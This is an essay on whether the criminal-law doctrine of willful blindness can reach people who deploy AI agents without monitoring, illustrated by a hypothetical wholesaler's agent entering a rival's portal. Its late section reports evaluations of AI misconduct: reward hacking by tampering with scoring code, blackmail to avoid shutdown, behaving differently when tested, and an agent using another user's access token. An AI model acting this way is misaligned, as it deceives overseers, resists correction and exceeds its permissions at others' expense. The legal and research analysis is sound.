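# Willful blindness and the deployment of unconstrained AI agents

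## Agents, deployers and the mental states that law distinguishes

Under the rule of willful blindness, courts treat a person who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. A standard example is a courier who guesses what is in a suitcase and deliberately doesn't open it. Prosecutors need the rule because many serious crimes depend on what the defendant knew, and people can avoid learning things on purpose. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability and AI for practicing lawyers, lists willful blindness as one way to prove a defendant's mental state in some cases.

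AI agents give people a new way to avoid knowing about illegal acts done on their behalf. A person or company can give an agent a goal, a browser and some passwords, then deliberately avoid monitoring what it does. If the agent breaks a law, the deployer may be able to say truthfully that they did not know. Whether this protects them from liability depends on how the law defines knowledge and on the choices they made when setting up the agent.

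### What a deployer chooses

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing, sending messages or running code, though there is no consensus definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says agents commonly plan with some independence and act over several steps toward a goal that a user has defined. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus ordinary software components that let it operate external tools. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answer does little until a person acts on it, an agent can carry out a bad action before anyone intervenes.

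The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the person or company that sets the agent to work and chooses its powers.

The first is the goal, which can be as open as the deployer likes. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers an instruction to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether unstated limits apply, and when the agent should come back for consent. A deployer can settle some of these questions by prescribing a detailed procedure.

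Permissions are the systems, credentials and actions that the deployer allows the agent to use. They can be narrow, such as reading one price list or writing to one spreadsheet, or broad, such as using a browser. IMDA points out that an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action that a person could take with them, without a specific tool for each site.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes a "read-only" setting, in which the agent needs approval to edit files or run commands, and a "workspace-write" setting, in which it can edit files and run routine commands inside one work area. The "danger-full-access" setting has no file or network boundaries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a sandbox much tighter than any of these, in which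 the agent has no network access of its own, a supervising program outside handles every connection, and the agent freezes if the supervisor disconnects.

An approval prompt is a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow an action. Deployers can set prompts separately from the sandbox, which limits what an action can reach. In Codex, full access means combining the approval policy "never" with the sandbox setting "danger-full-access". Anthropic's *Permission modes* makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, which also has a middle option, auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, although Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety. A missing prompt is therefore no longer a sign of an unusual setup, at least among programmers.

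Deployers also don't always control the approval prompts. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself (it created an email draft without asking), and that a user could prevent this only by revoking the tool. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Products change quickly and these details may already be out of date, but they are a reason to ask, in any real case, whether the deployer turned off a control or never had it.

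Where prompts appear, people often approve them with little scrutiny. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% reported approving by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites an earlier finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, which is hard to interpret alone because most requests may well deserve approval. Still, a deployer who left the prompts on may have learned less from them than a court would assume.

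The remaining choices concern what the deployer will be able to find out. Logs record what the agent did, and whether they are kept can depend on one setting. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex has a history file only if history persistence is on. Monitoring means that a person or another program watches the agent at work or checks on it afterwards. Testing means trying the agent out before it touches anything real. IMDA recommends monitoring, testing and a gradual rollout, but it accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. A deployer who does not watch each step is therefore doing something a government regulator expects.

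### The wholesaler

This section uses one example throughout. A wholesaler gives an agent a browser, a mailbox and a file of stored passwords, and tells it to find out rivals' prices. The wholesaler turns off approval prompts and keeps no logs. The agent enters a rival's private portal with a password it found. Nobody had instructed it to do this or forbidden it.

Nothing in the instruction is unlawful. Businesses look up each other's prices all the time, and Kolt gives market research as an ordinary example of an open-ended goal for an agent. The powers are more unusual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents ruled out ever letting an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. Some of the interviewees named passwords specifically. (These are software people, whom the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and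 online forums. Wholesalers may be more trusting.)

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, and the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove is the offense's mental-state requirement. American courts long sorted crimes into those of "general" and "specific" intent, terms that *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, criticizes as vague and confusing. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for legislatures, replaces them with four defined terms. The Code has no legal force of its own, and Congress never adopted it, but many states borrowed from it. For example, the New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXII Criminal Code* uses the same four terms.

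The Code attaches a mental state to each element of an offense separately. An element can be conduct, which is what the person does, an attendant circumstance, which is a fact that has to be true at the time, or a result, which is what the conduct brings about. If the offense is breaking into a computer and damaging it, then logging in is the conduct, the owner's lack of consent is a circumstance and the damage is a result. Someone can know about one of these but not another, so the question of whether they knew has to specify which element it is about.

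The definitions are in § 2.02(2). A person acts *purposely* toward conduct or a result when it is their conscious object to engage in that conduct or cause that result. Purpose is easier to satisfy for a circumstance, because it is enough that the person is aware the circumstance exists, or believes or hopes that it does.

*Knowledge* is awareness that one's conduct is of a certain nature or that a circumstance exists. A result lies in the future when the person acts, so the test there is awareness that the result is "practically certain" to follow. (For existing facts, § 2.02(7) also accepts awareness of a high probability, unless the person actually believes otherwise, which is one version of the willful blindness rule.)

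*Recklessness* means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will result. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. *Negligence* concerns a risk of the same description, but here the person was unaware of it and should have been aware, and the failure to notice must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. In other words, the reckless person saw the risk and the negligent person missed it. (Civil courts use the word negligence for something less than this, an ordinary lack of reasonable care.)

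*Strict liability*, which the Code calls absolute liability, means that the prosecutor need not prove any mental state for at least one element of an offense. The Code limits it to minor offenses called violations and to offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Under § 2.05(2), which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reproduces, a conviction for one of those other offenses normally counts as a violation too if it rests on absolute liability.

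The definitions apply to the wholesaler as follows, where the circumstance is the rival's lack of consent and the assumed result is that the agent's visits crash the portal.

| Mental state | The rival has not authorized the login | The portal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The wholesaler knows, believes or hopes that this is so | The wholesaler wants the crash |
| Knowledge | The wholesaler is aware that this is so | The wholesaler is aware that a crash is practically certain |
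| Recklessness | The wholesaler sees a serious risk that this is so and goes ahead | The wholesaler sees a serious risk of a crash and goes ahead |
| Negligence | The wholesaler misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | The wholesaler misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen |
| Strict liability | The wholesaler's state of mind is irrelevant | The wholesaler's state of mind is irrelevant, but the crash must be a probable consequence of what the wholesaler did |

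Under § 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also proved recklessness. If a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so the statute covers a reckless deployer but not a negligent one.

Agents make this scheme harder to apply in one respect. When a human intruder logs in, the login is plainly conduct. The wholesaler, however, launched an agent and typed nothing into the portal, so the login looks more like a result. This matters because a prosecutor who has to treat the login as a result must show that the wholesaler thought it practically certain to happen, which is hard to show for one password and one portal. The drafters of 1962 had no reason to decide whether such a login is conduct or a result.

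The Code's rule on omissions is another reason to focus on the launch. Under § 2.01(3), liability cannot rest on a failure to act alone unless the definition of the offense makes the failure sufficient or some other law imposes a duty to act. Keeping no logs appears to be a failure to act, so a prosecutor would probably build the case on the act of launching the agent with those powers and use the missing logs as evidence of the wholesaler's state of mind at the time.

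### Did the wholesaler know?

The mental state that matters is the wholesaler's. No law treats an AI agent as an offender, and Just Security discusses the criminal liability of AI itself only in a closing discussion of future superintelligence. A "person" in the *Model Penal Code* is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. If the wholesaler is a company, it has no mind of its own, so courts look to the people who work for it. The US Supreme Court settled the basic point in *New York Central* (1909), a case about a railroad whose assistant traffic manager was involved in illegal rebates to favored shippers. The Court reasoned that because corporations act only through their human agents, they can be criminally liable for what those people do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit.

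The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law on computer intrusion. If the wholesaler knew that the agent was going into the rival's portal without permission, and meant it to, a prosecutor can charge intentional access without authorization under subsection (a)(2), with up to five years in prison if the purpose was commercial advantage. If the wholesaler also intended to defraud, subsection (a)(4) may apply too. If the wholesaler only suspected the intrusion, a charge is much harder to bring, because recklessness appears in the definitions of these offenses only with respect to damage, in (a)(5)(B), and that offense still requires intentional access. If the possibility never occurred to the wholesaler, § 1030 does not apply. The rival could not sue under it either, because a civil claim under subsection (g) requires a violation, and would have to rely on other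 law, such as a state negligence claim. Liability under § 1030 therefore depends largely on whether suspicion plus deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, and on whether a rule that supplies knowledge can also supply intent.

The wholesaler both avoided information and failed to limit its agent's power. These are separate failures because they concern different settings. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats monitoring and activity logs as measures for visibility, and a sandbox as a way to confine what the agent can open and reach. A deployer can keep perfect logs and still create a large risk by giving the agent every password in the building. A deployer who keeps no logs of an agent that can only read public price lists has avoided information, but there was little to learn. Avoiding information raises questions of knowledge and willful blindness, while failing to limit power mostly raises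 questions of recklessness and negligence. Approval prompts are relevant to both because they show the deployer what is about to happen and offer a chance to stop it. The wholesaler gave up both the information and the chance to intervene with one setting.

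## Willful blindness in the case law

The wholesaler could tell a prosecutor that it didn't know the agent had entered the rival's portal, since nobody was watching and there is no log of the visit. Defendants have made that argument for more than 150 years, in cases about stolen metal, gambling and drugs, and judges developed the rule of willful blindness in response. But they have worded the rule in several ways, and some versions would apply to the wholesaler more easily than others.

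### English origins

English judges were already using the idea of willful blindness in 1861. In *R v Sleep*, an ironmonger was convicted of possessing naval stores made of copper that bore the Crown's mark. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the jury had found neither that he knew about the mark nor that he had willfully abstained from finding out. They implied that either finding would have been enough to convict him.

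Gambling cases followed. In the stock example, which an American judge later traced to *Bosley v Davies* (1875), an innkeeper believes that people are gambling in the back room and arranges not to go in. J. Ll. J. Edwards surveyed the English cases in 1954 and found that judges called this state of mind "wilful shutting of the eyes", "purposely abstaining from ascertaining" and "connivance", among other things.

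Glanville Williams, the author of a leading English textbook on criminal law, wrote that a court could find willful blindness "only where it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". The defendant must have suspected the fact, realized that it was probable, and avoided final confirmation in order to be able to deny knowledge later. Williams thought that judges tended to forget these limits, and that any wider rule would be the same as the civil rule against negligent ignorance.

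### *Jewell* and its dissent

American courts adopted the idea, mostly in drug cases. The best known is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car across the border. The friend refused, but Jewell accepted. He later told a drug agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk. He found nothing and assumed the border officers wouldn't either. At trial he admitted that he had seen "a void" in the trunk but had not investigated it. The void was a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana.

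The trial judge told the jury that even if Jewell was not actually aware of the marijuana, the government could win by proving that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

The majority argued mainly that "knowingly" in the drug statute does not require certainty. People ordinarily say that they know things of which they are less than certain, so a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable, and consciously avoids confirming it, can act knowingly. The majority also held that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, which scholars still dispute. Finally, the judges were worried about drug couriers, many of whom can truthfully testify that they never knew for certain what they were carrying. If only certain knowledge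 counted, a jury could convict such a courier only by disbelieving true testimony or ignoring the law.

Anthony Kennedy, then a circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell, but he objected that the trial judge had left out the high-probability requirement, which is that the defendant must believe the fact very probably exists. A person who lacks that belief can deliberately avoid the truth and still be innocent. Kennedy's example is a child on vacation in Mexico who decides to take home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without looking inside. The trial judge had also failed to say that the jury must acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. Without that instruction, a jury might convict him because a reasonable person would have searched harder, which is negligence.

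The majority conceded that the instruction was not ideal and that the trial judge should have covered both points. It let the conviction stand because, as it read the record, Jewell's lawyer had not objected on those grounds. The majority and the dissent still disagreed about what willful blindness is. In Kennedy's view, a person who is truly ignorant, however unreasonably, does not know, and a court may not replace the state of mind that Congress chose with another just because the two are equally bad.

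### Model Penal Code § 2.02(7)

Both sides in *Jewell* treated § 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code as a sound definition of knowledge. Under that section, if an offense requires knowledge that a particular fact exists, a person has that knowledge when "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist". The definition had already entered federal law through three Supreme Court cases between 1969 and 1973.

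Section 2.02(7) covers only existing facts. In their comment, the drafters wrote that whether a willfully blind person acts recklessly or knowingly is "a subtle but important question". They chose knowledge for existing facts but not for the results of the person's own conduct. Whether a suitcase contains drugs is an existing fact, but what an agent will do next week is not. If a court treats the agent's login as a result of the wholesaler's conduct, the provision does not help the prosecutor. The prosecutor would do better to rely on facts that exist at the time, such as the rival's ban on outsiders in the portal, or the agent's presence there while the wholesaler leaves the agent running.

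Section 2.02(7) does not require avoidance, either. Under it, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists already knows it, whether or not they tried to stay ignorant. Courts, including the Supreme Court, describe § 2.02(7) as the Code's version of willful blindness. Kenneth Simons, a law professor who reviewed hundreds of recent cases, therefore calls that description highly misleading in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*. The Code is also narrower than the old English rule in one respect. Rollin Perkins, another criminal law scholar, complained that it lets off a buyer who has notice that goods may be stolen, forms no belief either way, and shuts his eyes.

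The exception for actual belief protects people who are sincerely mistaken. If Jewell had looked in the trunk and honestly concluded that the car contained no drugs, he would not have known about the marijuana, even if any sensible person would have opened the compartment. In 1975, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed a conviction because the trial judge had refused to mention the exception.

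Even so, it is hard to say when the exception could apply. Simons asks whether someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a package contains drugs can also believe that it contains none, and finds this close to incoherent. Someone who puts the chance at 40% could believe that it contains none. But then that person would be acquitted under the exception, while another who also says 40% but has not settled on a belief would be convicted, which seems arbitrary. Much depends on how high a "high" probability is, and the Code gives no number. Simons thinks that the drafters meant more than 50%, partly because they called an Ohio law, which required only that a fact be "probable", more expansive than their own. The exception may be most useful as a reminder to juries that the question is what this defendant thought.

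### *Heredia* and the motive for not looking

By 2007 every regional federal appeals court except the one in Washington, D.C. had adopted the central holding of *Jewell*. Ninth Circuit judges disagreed about whether the jury also had to find that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught. This motive requirement is close to Williams's definition. Kennedy had included it in another dissent in 1977, and some later decisions copied it from there.

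The Ninth Circuit settled the point in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson, with her mother, another aunt and her two children, when Border Patrol agents stopped it at a checkpoint. The car smelled strongly of perfume, and the trunk held 349 pounds of marijuana surrounded by dryer sheets. Heredia testified that she had suspected drugs because her mother was nervous and was carrying a lot of cash. But she said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. Her lawyers argued that a motive requirement protects people who have a good reason for not investigating.

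Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, answered that the word "deliberately" already protects them, because a decision shaped by coercion, an emergency or "lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. He considered motive otherwise irrelevant. The question is whether the defendant had enough information to count as knowing, and the reason for not checking further doesn't change how much information the defendant had. On this view the drug statute punishes people who know what they are carrying and people who "don't know because they don't want to know".

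Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result because Heredia had not raised the point at trial, but he thought the new rule was far too broad. He wrote that FedEx and the bus companies know some of what they carry must contain drugs and skip inspections to save time and money, so without a motive requirement they would be felons. Kozinski replied that a tiny share of illegal packages among tens of thousands does not create a high probability that any particular one is illegal. He added that a carrier may properly be liable if it does not investigate a package leaking white powder.

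Four dissenters, led by Judge Susan Graber, would not have applied the doctrine to this statute. They argued that Congress knew how to punish something less than knowledge, because it had written phrases such as "having reasonable cause to believe" into neighboring parts of the same drug law. Graber also thought the instruction unnecessary, since sensible juries will infer a drug courier's knowledge from the courier's behavior.

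### *Global-Tech v. SEB*

The Supreme Court set out a general test for willful blindness in 2011, in a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had invented a fryer whose outer surface stays cool, which it patented and sold in the United States under the T-Fal brand. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha to supply it with fryers in 1997. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it would carry no US patent markings, and copied its technology. The National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Establishes State-of-Mind Requirement for Inducing Infringement Liability* (2011), by SEB's own law firm, reports that Pentalpha then hired a patent attorney to search for patents its product might infringe, but did not tell the attorney that the product was a copy. The attorney missed SEB's patent and wrote that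 the fryer infringed none of the patents found in the search.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and won. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld the verdict because Pentalpha had shown "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court affirmed by eight votes to one but rejected that standard (Rantanen, 2011). It held that an inducer must know that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that willful blindness can count as knowledge.

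Justice Samuel Alito's opinion reduced the various versions of the rule to two requirements. The defendant must personally believe the fact to be highly probable, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact", which is the deliberate-avoidance requirement. As evidence of belief, Alito pointed out that SEB's fryer was selling well in the United States and that Pentalpha had copied everything except its cosmetic features, which made sense only if the company thought the technology valuable. As evidence of avoidance, he noted that Pentalpha's chief executive held US patents himself and knew that models made for foreign markets usually lack US markings, yet copied a foreign model. The Court also saw no reason to keep the copying from the attorney "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Such a motive is not part of the test, but Simons notes that the Court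 relied on it when weighing the evidence.

The Court also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. Willfully blind people act deliberately to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing, and "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". A reckless person "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk". A negligent person should have known of a similar risk but did not. The Federal Circuit's standard was too loose because it required only indifference to a known risk, without a high probability of wrongdoing or any active effort to stay ignorant.

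Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. He argued, much as he had in *Jewell*, that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court was endorsing the doctrine for criminal law in a case with no criminal defendant. He was right about the effect, since appeals courts now use the *Global-Tech* test in criminal cases.

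Pentalpha commissioned a check but withheld the one fact that would have made the check work. Someone who deploys an AI agent would be doing something similar if they paid for a safety test but hid from the testers which passwords the agent would get.

### Why failing to ask is not enough

Most people who fail to find something out have done much less than Pentalpha to avoid knowing it. *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, concerned one of them, a gambler named Nicholas Janis. He co-owned a small house in Bridgeview, Illinois, and rented it to an acquaintance from a gambling ring. The ring used it as a "wireroom", a place for taking bets by telephone, and an aide to the head of the ring often paid the rent. Another gambler testified that he had guessed what the house was for from facts that Janis knew at least as well.

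The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich instruction," which allows jurors to infer that a defendant knew something if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The jury convicted Janis of running the gambling business or helping to run it. On appeal, the government pointed out that the house was just off his route to work, so he could easily have driven past to see what was happening, but he never did.

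Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, held that giving the instruction was a mistake and ordered a new trial. Ostriches, by reputation, are "not merely careless birds", because they bury their heads so as not to see. Janis would have been avoiding knowledge if the house had stood on the main road and he had changed his route so as not to pass it. Instead, he "failed to display curiosity, but he did nothing to prevent the truth" from reaching him. Posner contrasted him with a drug dealer who stayed away from deliveries, or pretended to be fussing under the hood of his car, so that he could deny knowledge of them.

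Posner allowed that the effort to avoid knowledge can be mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will", as when a man buys scotch that he must believe is stolen and resolutely refuses to find out for sure. Later judges of the same court have admitted that this is hard to tell apart from an ordinary lack of interest. Simons finds it troubling that a bare decision not to ask could be enough, and reads *Global-Tech* as requiring affirmative steps.

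### How judges now instruct juries

The Ninth Circuit's committee on jury instructions revised its model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, in March 2024. The instruction allows a jury to find knowledge if the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth, but not if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". It doesn't exclude recklessness, although Kleinfeld had wanted the judge to do so expressly. Simons found the same omission in many decisions since *Global-Tech*. In a 2018 export case in New York, the trial judge told the jury to look for awareness of a high probability plus "deliberate disregard" of it, which sounds much like the definition of recklessness.

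The Seventh Circuit has moved closer to the Supreme Court's wording. In its *United States v. David Pierotti*, a 2015 false-statement case, the trial judge required "a strong suspicion" and deliberate avoidance, and told jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". A decision of August 27, 2026, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), shows a stricter test. The jury had to find that the defendant believed the fact to be highly probable and took deliberate action to avoid learning it.

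Carrie Musselman owned an Illinois clinic that treated chronic pain with a small device that staff stuck to the patient's ear. The clinic paid $500 or less for each device and received about $6,500 from Medicare by billing it under a code for surgically implanted devices. When an employee sent her an article that cast doubt on the billing, Musselman asked the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant who worked for his company, and the consultant approved the code. She would not put a worried employee in touch with the consultant, and she threw away research that another employee gave her. A jury convicted her of healthcare fraud and wire fraud, and the appeals court held that the evidence supported the ostrich instruction. According to LAW.co's summary, the court relied on the red flags she had seen, her use of interested parties instead of independent ones, and her failure to ask obvious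 questions despite her heightened obligations as owner.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Giovannetti*, which favors acquittal, unless duty explains the difference. In *Macias*, a 2015 smuggling case that Simons quotes, the Seventh Circuit suggested that it does, reasoning that not asking questions can be equivalent to evasion when it is "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty". People expect an owner to understand what her clinic bills, but they don't expect a landlord to drive past his tenants' house. A wholesaler that runs an agent for its own business looks more like Musselman than like Janis.

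The courts still differ in other ways. The First and Eleventh Circuits (New England and the southeast) appear to keep the motive requirement that the Ninth dropped, though Simons thinks *Global-Tech* has narrowed such differences. Judges almost never define "high probability", and a commentary on *Global-Tech* on the legal site Mondaq predicted that the term would confuse juries. Courts also disagree about when to give the instruction. Some refuse it, as Posner did, if the evidence points either to actual knowledge or to innocence. The Ninth Circuit allows it whenever a jury could rationally reject the evidence of actual knowledge and still find willful blindness. State courts use the doctrine less often, and North Carolina's courts reject it.

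Simons reports that appeals courts often find errors in these jury instructions but almost never reverse, usually because there was enough evidence of actual knowledge anyway. An appeal over the wording is therefore unlikely to help a deployer. The more important dispute is over what the jury hears about warnings, settings and messages.

### Canada and England

Canadian judges put more weight on the failure to inquire. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and terrorized her, and she went along with sex to protect herself. He knew that she had complained of rape after a similar episode a few weeks before. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he honestly believed that she consented. An appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction. It held that recklessness means seeing a risk and going ahead, while willful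 blindness means seeing the need to inquire and choosing not to because one does not want to know the truth. Because the man had deceived himself, his sincere belief was no defense, though it might have been under § 2.02(7).

The court tightened the rule in *R. v. Briscoe* (2010). Briscoe had driven a group to a secluded golf course where some of them raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl, and he told the police that he had not wanted to see what they did. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge without considering willful blindness, and the Supreme Court agreed that there had to be a new trial. It explained that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge wherever an offense requires knowledge. The accused must be suspicious enough to see the need for further inquiries and must deliberately choose not to make them, so merely failing to inquire is not enough. But a Canadian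 court does not require a separate act of avoidance, such as changing a commute, because deliberately choosing not to ask counts as avoidance.

English criminal courts tend to treat willful blindness as evidence of knowledge. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), about an unlicensed sex shop, the House of Lords said that a court may infer knowledge from proof that the defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or did not ask because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. This is close to Graber's position in *Heredia*, because the prosecution must still prove knowledge.

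The fullest English account comes from a civil case, *The Star Sea* (2001). Fire had wrecked a ship whose master did not know how to use its carbon dioxide extinguishing system. The insurers did not have to pay if the owners had knowingly sent the ship to sea in an unfit state. They argued that the owners had "blind-eye knowledge", a term that refers to Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Fires on other ships under the same management had already given the owners cause for concern. The trial judge agreed with the insurers, but the House of Lords did not. Lord Scott required a suspicion that the relevant facts exist and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming them. He added that the suspicion must have firm grounds and concern specific facts, so neither vague unease nor gross negligence is enough. Under this test, a deployer who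 felt only general unease about agents would not have blind-eye knowledge, but one who had firm grounds to suspect that its agent was using a particular rival's password, and chose not to check, would.

| Source of the rule | Belief or suspicion | Avoidance | Motive and contrary belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Penal Code § 2.02(7) | Awareness of a high probability | None | Actual belief that the fact does not exist defeats knowledge |
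| US Supreme Court, *Global-Tech* | Subjective belief in a high probability | Deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact | Motive is not an element but can be evidence |
| Ninth Circuit | Awareness of a high probability | Deliberate avoidance of the truth | Motive is not an element; contrary belief defeats knowledge |
| Seventh Circuit | Belief that the fact is highly probable | Deliberate action; whether a purely mental effort is enough remains in doubt | Motive is not an element |
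| First and Eleventh Circuits | Awareness of a high probability | Deliberate avoidance | The defendant's motive must apparently be to avoid liability |
| Canada | Suspicion strong enough that the person sees the need to inquire | Deliberate choice not to inquire | The person does not want to know the truth; a belief that rests on self-deception is no defense |
| England, *The Star Sea* (civil) | Well-grounded suspicion about specific facts | Deliberate decision not to confirm them | Gross negligence is not enough |

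## Believing that an agent will very probably break the law

Every version of the rule starts from a belief about a fact. In the drug cases, the relevant fact was clear, since Jewell either thought there was probably marijuana in the car or he didn't. With an AI agent, it is harder to say which fact the deployer's belief must concern. The wholesaler might believe that AI agents sometimes break the law, that its own agent will break some law in the coming month, or that its agent is logging in to a particular rival's portal without permission. Someone could be certain that agents in general misbehave without ever having thought about that portal.

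The belief a prosecutor must prove depends on the charge. In an intrusion case, the prosecutor has to show that the wholesaler believed the agent would access a particular computer without its owner's consent. A belief that agents are unreliable is some evidence that the wholesaler suspected this login, but the jury still has to infer the specific suspicion from the general belief. *Global-Tech* also requires that the belief be the defendant's own, so a published failure rate counts against a deployer only if the deployer knew of it or had independently reached a similar view.

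### Before and after the launch

The agent has done nothing yet at launch, so the Model Penal Code's stricter test for results, practical certainty, may apply to what it does later. Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival bans outsiders from the portal and a 70% chance that the agent will log in. If 70% counts as a high probability, the wholesaler knows about the ban, because the ban is an existing fact. But 70% is not practical certainty, so if the login counts as a result, the wholesaler does not know about it, and the prosecutor must prove knowledge of both.

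This difficulty did not arise in the leading cases, because the defendants wanted the conduct to happen. Jewell meant to drive the car across the border, and Pentalpha meant its customers to sell the fryers. They avoided learning a fact about that conduct (what was in the trunk, or whether a patent covered the design), whereas the wholesaler has avoided learning about the conduct itself.

A prosecutor could try to restate the prediction as a present fact. When the agent is launched, it is already either true or false that, given this instruction and this file, it will use any password that gets it the prices. A trial run would have shown which. The argument has some force, because the owner of a vicious dog similarly knows something about the dog before it bites anyone. But almost any prediction can be reworded as a claim about the present, and a court that always accepted the rewording would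 erase the Code's distinction between facts and results. I would be surprised if the argument worked without something concrete, such as an instruction that the agent could not carry out lawfully.

Once the agent has acted, someone can look up what it did. If it logs in to the portal on Tuesday, the login is in the rival's server records by Wednesday, and it would be in the wholesaler's own logs if the wholesaler kept any. If the wholesaler then believes that the login very probably happened, that belief meets the ordinary high-probability requirement, and practical certainty is no longer needed.

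The guilty state of mind still has to accompany the act, so a belief formed on Wednesday does not make Tuesday's login a knowing one. It bears on what the wholesaler does next, such as starting another run with the same passwords or using the prices. (Federal law separately punishes people who receive trade secrets knowing that someone took them without authorization.) A deployer who simply leaves an agent running makes no obvious new decision, so prosecutors will look for one, such as assigning a new task or adding a password.

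### What evaluators have measured

A deployer should judge how likely misconduct is partly by how often agents misbehave, and measured rates vary widely with the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on a set of AI research tasks. The rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the scoring code.

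Contrived tests can produce much higher figures. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, and they knew of no such behavior in real use. In a further experiment, the same model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

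Developers have since replaced all these models, so the numbers don't measure how today's agents behave, and they don't cover the wholesaler's task. An incident in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety report it published with that model, is closer to the wholesaler example. The model needed access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but had no login. It found an access token that it knew belonged to another user and used it without asking. Anthropic described this kind of behavior as occasional, so the incident is better evidence that an agent can act this way than of how often one will.

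None of these evaluations measured crime. Cheating on a score is not an offense, and blackmailing a fictional executive harms nobody. A deployer who has read them all could reasonably believe that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but still not know how often an agent that looks up prices will use a password it shouldn't. Trial runs with the deployer's own instruction and passwords would be far better evidence of that.

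### A small risk in bulk

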